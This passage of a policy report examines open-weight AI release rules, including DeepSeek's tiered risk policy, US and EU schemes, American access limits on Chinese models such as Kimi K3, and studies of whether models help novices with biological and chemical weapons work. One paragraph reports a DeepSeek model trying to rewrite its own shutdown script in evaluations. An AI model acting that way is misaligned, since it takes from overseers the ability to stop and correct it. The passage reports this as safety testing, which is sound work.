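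The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people on a large scale, and loss of human control over the model. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which most American developers include. It requires separate assessments for offering a model through DeepSeek's website or programming interface and for publishing its weights, so a model could be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish.

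*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, describes the assessment in detail. In each of the four areas, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the planned form of release would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators also test the model without the filters that run on its servers.

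DeepSeek had commissioned an earlier outside evaluation from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that co-wrote the framework with the green, yellow and red zones. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the host's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. Testing only the hosted version would have missed the higher rate that someone running a downloaded copy could see.

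DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the comparison is separate for each area and doesn't use overall benchmark rankings. A model that is mediocre on average can therefore still be in the top tier for biology.

| Tier in one risk area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
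|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, a staged release considered, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines; otherwise no release |

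The red lines are outcomes that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. They come from a general risk framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. The analysis covers who might use the model, where, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For an L2 model, DeepSeek prioritises precautions that still work after publication, which favours changes to the weights over filters on a server.

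DeepSeek says it won't go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable in any tier. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from management and teams including security, law, policy and product, and can invite outside experts.

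DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by December 4, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that users had saved. ChinaTechNews wrote about the policy the next day as if it were in force and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek seems not to have explained the removal or restored the document, so nobody outside the company can be sure that the policy still applies.

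### One model under three schemes

Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a new model that it trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold. On a set of 100 cyber tasks, the new model solves 60, the best existing open-weight model solves 50 and the best closed model solves 80. In the other risk areas, the new model is weaker than existing open-weight models.

| Scheme | What decides the treatment | What the company must do before publishing |
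|---|---|---|
| US framework of August 2026 | The weights will be open | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Training compute is above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, guard the weights until release |
| DeepSeek's policy | 60 is between 50 and 80, so the model is L2 in cyber | Red-line analysis, precautions, a test without the host's filters, committee approval |

In the United States the model would get no review. An official later promised to include open-weight models once they reach the frontier, but this one probably wouldn't qualify, because it is 20 tasks behind the best closed model. The June order might have covered it, depending on where the NSA set its secret threshold.

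The EU would put the model in its upper tier because of the compute used to train it, whatever its cyber score. An identical model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would be in that tier only if the Commission designated it. Both models would be in the same DeepSeek tier, since DeepSeek's tiers depend on what a model can do.

None of these schemes would automatically stop the release. Under the EU Act and DeepSeek's policy, the company would at least have to look for dangerous cyber abilities while it could still keep the weights private.

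### When rivals release stronger models

Tiers based on comparison with other models become looser as those models improve. Suppose that six months later the best open-weight model solves 65 of the cyber tasks and the best closed model solves 90. The table also includes a more capable model that solves 85.

| | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of the model that solves 60 | Tier of the model that solves 85 |
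|---|---|---|---|---|
| When finished | 50 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| Six months later | 65 | 90 | L1 | L2 |

Both models drop a tier, although nobody has changed their weights. The drop is fairly easy to defend for the weaker model, whose marginal risk is small because anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download something better.

The same defence doesn't work for the stronger model. Its tier dropped because a company improved its closed model, but attackers can't download that model, and the host can filter their requests. The best model they can download solves 65 tasks, so publishing the one that solves 85 would add 20 at once. Its developer would only have had to wait to escape the rule against publishing without a documented margin. Defenders may have used the closed models in the meantime to find and repair flaws, which would be a better reason to relax the rule, though this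 is more plausible in software than in biology.

A supporter of DeepSeek's approach can reply that the red lines don't change when rivals improve. DeepSeek mainly uses the comparison to decide how closely to examine a model, and an L2 model still goes through the red-line analysis. A model can also reach L3 without being much use to an attacker. If the best closed model solved only 5 of the 100 tasks, for example, a model that solved 6 would be L3. So it makes sense to allow an L3 release when there is a wide safety margin.

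The reply is weaker for L1 models, which DeepSeek can publish without a red-line analysis. If another company publishes a dangerous model, every weaker model becomes L1, including any that are also dangerous. DeepSeek's own L2 releases would also raise the open-weight baseline for later models. The policy partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether a series of small increases in risk has added up to a large one.

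A simple solution would be to add a fixed level of ability above which every model gets the red-line analysis, whatever rivals have published. The comparison with existing models could then inform the release decision without determining whether a model above that level gets the analysis.

### Companies that judge themselves

Under its policy, DeepSeek tests its own model, and a weak test produces a low score and therefore an easier tier. DeepSeek says the people who evaluate models are independent of those who manage releases, but both groups work for the company, and its managers sit on the committee. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis of its safety margins. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether an L3 model was far below a red line or just under it.

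刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questioned whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Companies can withdraw rules they wrote themselves, and the document's disappearance after a day makes the doubt more reasonable, whatever the explanation turns out to be.

Publication provides a partial check on a developer's own testing. DeepSeek says each release will come with a model card that lists the risks it assessed, summarises the results and gives the reasons for releasing the model. Other researchers can then test the weights and find out whether DeepSeek reported its results honestly, which is harder with a closed model. The threat of exposure may encourage developers to test carefully, but it can't help once a dangerous model is public.

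Mandatory outside review before publication would help, but both options Sexton considers have problems. CAISI could decide which models are safe to release, and it would have the easiest access to classified information. But its budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. A White House with direct power over releases could also use that power against companies it dislikes. Licensed private auditors would be further from politics, but the developers would be paying them, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

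For open weights, wrongly allowing a release is probably worse than wrongly refusing one, because only the refusal can be reversed. A reasonable compromise would let developers assess their less capable models themselves and require an outside decision for any model that would be the most dangerous one available for download. Few releases would need an outside decision, so even a small agency might be able to keep up.

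### Testing a model whose safeguards users can remove

Some critics think testing open-weight models is pointless because reviewers might approve a model that refuses dangerous requests, and an attacker could then remove the refusals.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distilling them into new ones. That is true, but it is harder than with downloaded weights, where no host can intervene. The host of a closed model runs the fine-tuning service and can reject a suspicious job. Distillation takes a large number of requests, which the host may notice, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. His stronger argument is that the possibility of removing safeguards is a poor reason not to build them, because they still stop careless users and attackers with little skill.

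The more convincing reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards first. If they measure what the model can do without them, an attacker who removes them later gets nothing the reviewers haven't already considered. DeepSeek's test does this only in part. It switches off the filters on the company's servers, but the refusals trained into the weights may still hide some of what the model can do. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the most that a skilled and well-funded team could get out of the weights by retraining them. Such a team could also publish the altered model, which would let people without its skills use it.

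So the objection is a good reason not to approve a model on the grounds that it refuses dangerous requests, but it is a poor argument against testing what the model can do. After a bad result, the developer can abandon the model, offer it only as a hosted service, or try to remove the dangerous ability and test again. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. In this type of work, developers try to confine dangerous abilities to parts of the model that they can leave out of a release, though they have tried this only in small models so far.

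A government can enforce a refusal to allow a model's release against a developer in its own country, but not against one abroad. Opponents of a ban say that attackers would simply download the foreign model. MacCarthy thinks this would be harder than it sounds, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these companies. He says that outlawing a model that had failed its tests would push it underground, where ordinary users wouldn't look for it. He concedes that American law doesn't reach foreign hosts and developers, and that the remedy is cooperation, above all with China.

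Amodei also thinks that testing has to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. MacCarthy would give China another reason to agree by making access to the American market depend on passing the tests, for both open and closed models. He argues that the United States has given up that leverage by exempting open models.

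## The case for controlling access to models already published

If the United States required every capable model to pass a test before release, Meta and Nvidia would have to comply, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could still publish from China. Some officials and lawyers therefore want the government to regulate the services through which people obtain and run published models. Many Americans who use a Chinese model download it from an American website or run it on computers rented from an American company, and US law applies to both. The US government also has some control over the chips that Chinese developers need for their next model. Khawam supports a limited version of this approach, arguing that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints.

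### Kimi K3

The idea of controlling access to published models gained support in July 2026 because of Kimi K3. The Beijing company Moonshot announced the model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet built, according to *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and it cost roughly 40% less, according to *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026).

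K3 was further behind at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it before the weights came out and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the best American models ran code of their choice in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

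The testers switched off the filters around the American models, which ordinary customers would have had to get past, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker, the practical gap between the models was therefore probably smaller than the gap in these scores.

Officials mostly complained about theft. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). On July 22 he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable (Caixin Global, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft (Axios, 2026, *AI+ Government*). China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation and said distillation is common in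 both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

### The limits under discussion

Parts of the administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 officials considered a trade blacklist, supply-chain rules, liability for companies that host Chinese models, and a public warning against using them. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all four measures. By the time K3 appeared, some of those opponents had left.

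The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then spent weeks debating the options with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options now included banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. On July 24, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. The administration backed off after Silicon Valley objected, and turned to making American models more competitive.

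| Measure | Where it acts | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List or sanctions | Business with the developer | Threatened; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Supply-chain rules | Sale and use of foreign technology in the US | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
| Duties on hosts | Companies that run the model for others | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
| Removal from download sites | Public copies | No federal order |
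| Procurement bans | Government agencies and their suppliers | Proposed in two bills |
| Chip limits | Training and large-scale use by Chinese companies | Rule on remote access in force since November 19 |
| Limits on distillation | Access to American closed models | Mostly companies' own defences |

### Blacklists and supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Axios reported that listing a Chinese AI company would effectively cut off American access to its models. That probably overstates the effect, because the list restricts exports to a company, and downloading its model isn't an export to it. Commerce put Z.AI, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and eighteen months later Hugging Face, an American company, was using Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate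 a break-in.

A listing can still discourage use. Large companies' lawyers tend to avoid listed firms, and an American hosting company might hesitate to work with the developer to get a new model running well. Treasury sanctions would go further because they can bar Americans from nearly all dealings with a company, including paying for a licence or a subscription.

Supply-chain rules let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology that a foreign adversary could control. In June 2024 the department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Existing customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model doesn't need updates to keep working as well as it did, so a similar ban would mostly affect later versions.

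Supply-chain rules and most sanctions rely on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges cited that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep offering Chinese weights would probably argue that the exemption covers them too.

### Export law before and after publication

While a developer keeps its weights private, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send them abroad or to share them with a foreign national inside the United States. The Biden administration's 2025 rule would have required such licences for the largest closed models. The department formally removed that rule's category for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

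Section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts "published" software, which roughly means software that anyone can get and pass on freely. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that an open-weight model might not qualify if its licence restricts redistribution. For most open models, though, a developer can escape the controls by publishing the weights.

Commerce wrote this exemption into its own regulations and could narrow it, as it has for guns. Since 2020, ready-to-use computer files for 3D-printing a gun have remained under export control even after someone posts them online. The department could write a similar exception for the weights of models that fail a test for, say, biological risk. An American developer would then need a licence to upload them. But the exception would do little about a Chinese developer that uploads weights in China, which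 is the problem this approach is meant to solve.

After a model's weights are published, export law is easier to apply to services that run the model than to copies of the files. An American company that runs K3 for foreign customers is easy to find and regulate, but it may not be exporting anything, because its customers send requests and get answers without receiving the weights. The June directive against Anthropic raised the same question. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that it is "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, though some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. According to Harvard Law Review's blog, even Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exemption for published software. A company hosting weights that anyone can download would have a much stronger claim.

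### Weights as speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is harder to make for weights, since people can't read them. The next year another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A court might apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make weapons.

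In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections. When courts allow a government to license speech, they usually expect clear criteria, a fast decision and prompt review by a judge. A mandatory version of the August framework would have trouble meeting this standard while its text stayed secret. A licence requirement could also count as a prior restraint, which American courts rarely permit because it stops a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

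Moonshot can't claim First Amendment rights for what it publishes in China, but its American users have their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Hosts and researchers could cite that case against a ban on downloading Chinese weights. Limits on chips and government purchases are much safer legally because they don't stop anyone from publishing or reading.

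### Hosts and download sites

Opponents of access limits say copies of a model spread too fast for anyone to stop. Supporters reply that most people still depend on a few websites and cloud companies. Both can be true of a model as large as K3.

At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A data centre with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could download the model in about 19 minutes, compared with about 31 hours on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Either way, someone only has to download it once and can then share it.

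Running the model is harder. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Few people own such machines. Even Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But people can rent the servers. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. That price would deter a teenager but not an established ransomware gang, and a government would have its own computers.

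A duty on hosts would work best for companies that offer K3 as a ready-made service. They know which model they run and could check customers' identities, filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts, so their customers would in effect be using a closed model. A company that only rents out machines knows much less, because customers can load any weights. To enforce a ban on a particular model, it would have to look inside customers' files, which hospitals and banks would not accept. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but the rule never took effect.

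The hosting order that the White House considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. It was meant to protect the hosts' customers from hidden flaws or backdoors. It would not necessarily have stopped a customer from using a model to attack someone else, so it is weak evidence that the administration had a plan for misuse.

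Removing K3 from Hugging Face would be simple, and many casual users wouldn't look any further. Other users would get it from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope or through file-sharing networks. Hugging Face could automatically block exact copies, but a copy with even slightly changed weights would get through. Removal is also less useful for smaller models, which people can run on a laptop without renting hardware.

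### Government purchasing

Procurement bans are the easiest limits to enforce, because the government only has to control its own agencies and suppliers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, including the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

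Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would keep models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department. It would also cover "derivative models", those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Without this clause, a supplier could rename a Chinese model and sell it, but the clause may also require suppliers to know the history of every model in their products. That history is hard to trace for a distilled model, which need not contain any of the original's weights.

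Both measures could protect government data and reduce dependence on China. They would do almost nothing about biological or cyber attacks, because they apply to companies that sell software to the Pentagon and would not restrict attackers.

### Chips and distillation

A shortage of chips affects the next Chinese model more directly than any of these measures. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

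According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip power. This equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A customer running one copy of K3 on 16 similar chips would be far below the limit. The rule therefore restricts training and commercial services but not small-scale use of existing models.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead. Forecasts made within days of the rule suggest it may work. Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, might not appear until 2027, and the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).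 But Chinese companies have alternatives. Nusca reported in July that Z.AI had built a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips.

American companies and officials also want to stop the other shortcut, distillation. In October Anthropic introduced a system to detect customers who extract a model's abilities in bulk, and made it harder for them to collect the model's reasoning. Anthropic put the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags below 0.1%, according to Zhou. It estimated that the measures cut the reasoning available for extraction by 90 to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It wants other companies to do the same, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action.

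Limits on chips and distillation can delay a dangerous open-weight model without anyone having to find and delete copies, but they are imprecise. They block chip sales even to a Chinese company working on a harmless translation model, and they don't prevent an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

### Ordinary firms and determined attackers

Most access limits would affect law-abiding companies more than attackers. Nearly 200 American start-ups warned that broad restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen larger closed developers, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. A start-up that has built its product on K3 would have to switch models, retest the product and perhaps pay more. It would probably switch even if the law were unclear, because investors and customers dislike legal risk.

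A determined attacker could keep an old copy, rent computers through a front company or use a host outside the United States. According to an analysis in Just Security, export controls on open models also do little about misuse inside the country, and making developers check who their users are would destroy the open access that makes these models valuable.

Access limits can still help, because many attackers are neither skilled nor determined. Someone who has to find an unofficial copy, rent 16 chips and set up the software may give up or make a mistake that investigators notice. These obstacles are most useful against people acting on impulse and least useful against states. Access limits would do more good if they applied to any model that had failed a test for dangerous abilities, wherever it came from. A rule against Chinese models would have covered K3, which was well behind the best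 American models at hacking, but not an American open-weight model that was better at hacking than K3.

### The September talks

Foreign developers would be easier to reach if their own governments set similar rules. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on September 24 and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought this mattered more than the summit's trade deals.

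Trump and Xi didn't agree on any binding limits. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), the concrete results were a continuing dialogue and a plan to discuss a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved.

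A notification system could help the United States and China respond to an attack that used an open-weight model, but a warning after the attack would come too late to affect the model's release. To affect the release, the two governments would have to share test results while the developer still had the only copy. China faces the same threats, but sharing results would also show each government how capable the other's models were, and two months later Washington was tightening its limits on the chips that Chinese companies use.

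## How much models help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

AI models help novices a great deal with written biology problems. Whether they help novices do the same work in a laboratory is much less certain, and the largest trial so far found no clear effect. There is less evidence on chemical weapons, and very little public evidence on nuclear ones.

Researchers can't ethically test how many people manage to build a weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes. Some studies have participants write attack plans or answer expert-level questions. Others have participants do harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills, which is slower and more expensive but much closer to the real task.

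### Attack plans on paper

In a planning trial, people plan an attack with or without a model, and experts grade the plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, on a model that Amazon had not yet released (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial comparing Beam, the American start-up's new open-weight model, with Kimi K3.

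| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet, with or without a model from summer 2023 | No significant difference in how workable the biological plans were (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
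| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of about 8 to 10 | Internet, with or without a Claude model | Scores 1.70 times the control group's with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 people in biology, 137 in chemistry | Search engine, with or without the Amazon model | No confirmed uplift in either |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 people without science backgrounds | Beam or Kimi K3, with no group lacking a model | Median score of zero in both groups |

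The 2024 trials were too small to detect anything but a large effect, and the models they used are now far out of date. RAND's p-value means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, which would fit the idea that trained people get more out of a model, but both gains could easily be due to chance.

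Anthropic's trials showed a much bigger effect. People with only the internet earned about 25% of the available marks, and people who also had Opus 4 earned about 63%. The groups were tiny, but Anthropic put extra protections on Opus 4 partly because of this result.

Gupta and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting uplift as confirmed only if the model improved both the plans that people wrote from scratch and those they had already drafted without it. Each improvement also had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Uplift wasn't confirmed for either biological or chemical plans, although the model came close to the standard on the non-scientific parts of revised chemical plans. The experts' lowest average estimates of the chance that a model-assisted plan would lead to a weapon's release were 7% for biological weapons and 11% for chemical weapons. The model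 may still have helped, because a strict standard prevents false alarms but can miss moderate uplift.

In the trial by Reflection AI, eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. The most worrying result, which the medians don't reflect, is that one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. An attack needs only one capable person, so the typical novice's low score is not very reassuring. On the other hand, one success among ten people is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The trial is at best weak evidence for a narrower claim, that Beam helps novices no more than a model they could already download.

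### Expert-level questions

Researchers can also test models without human users. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments and leaves out openly hazardous material. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a closed model from 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

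A high score shows that the model can give correct answers, but a novice still has to get the model to produce them and recognise the good ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each did longer design or coding tasks under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

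Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with models, which is still a large effect. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, compared with 10% for novices without them and 31% for experts. UK AISI also reported in December 2025 that novices with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for one difficult laboratory procedure.

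Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On general molecular biology, for example, they scored 25% with help, while the best model scored 49% alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested people on a long virology problem and gave them all the key scientific paper. Models made no clear difference there, with people scoring 53% with them and 58% without. An error in the instructions and some refusals make that result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the benefit of models comes from finding the right information. If so, someone who already knows where to look would gain less.

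### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest public trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers, most of them at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 people could use the internet with AI blocked.

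Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together used a harmless stand-in to imitate how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The table shows the results consistent with that interval, assuming for simplicity that the control group's 6.6% is exact.

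| Possible true effect of the models | Success rate with models | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Halve success | 3.3% | Yes |
| No effect | 6.6% | Yes |
| Double success | 13.2% | Yes |
| Triple success | 19.7% | No |
| Quadruple success | 26.3% | No |

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple novices' success at this work, but poor evidence that they didn't double it. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which is still inside the interval. The work turned out to be so hard that few people in either group finished, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

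Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In one basic task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without reached the stage. The researchers then combined the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. A modest benefit is probably the best guess for models of that age, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they fixed in advance.

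### Why exams and laboratory results differ

The two results are compatible with models having the same modest effect on computer-based tasks and laboratory work, although a bigger effect on computer-based tasks seems more likely. At the low end of the confidence interval in the study of computer-based tasks, models raise accuracy from 5% to about 12%, or 2.4 times. The laboratory trial's results are consistent with an effect of up to 2.62 times.

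One reason is that written tests don't require manual skill. In a laboratory, people have to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, both of which are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Novices also used the models badly. Experts who write exam questions include the technical details that a model needs, but a novice may not know which details matter. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and people who ordered materials sooner with a model's help were no more likely to order the right ones. By the last week, people with models thought them less useful than they had in week two, while people without models had become more convinced that one would have helped.

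*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about them, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

The time limit could have affected the result too. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, and couldn't study at home, while an attacker might spend years. But they had a fully equipped laboratory with the right materials in stock, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. Their success rates could therefore be lower or higher than a real attacker's.

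The biggest problem with applying the trial today is probably that its participants mostly used older models, such as o3 and Opus 4. Newer models score higher on written tests, and some can do part of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on all three of its computer-based biology tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model also assembled DNA correctly. Such robots could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, though someone would still have to buy and maintain one.

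### Open-weight models on the same tests

Open-weight models were already close to closed ones in 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released that August, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed model o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to Zhang's study of threat actors. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

The next table compares more recent models on four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The open-weight scores come from Reflection AI, which tested 13 models. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers OpenAI's flagship model from June 2026.

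| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 21–22% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% | No score in the summary |
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | About 60% |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 68% |

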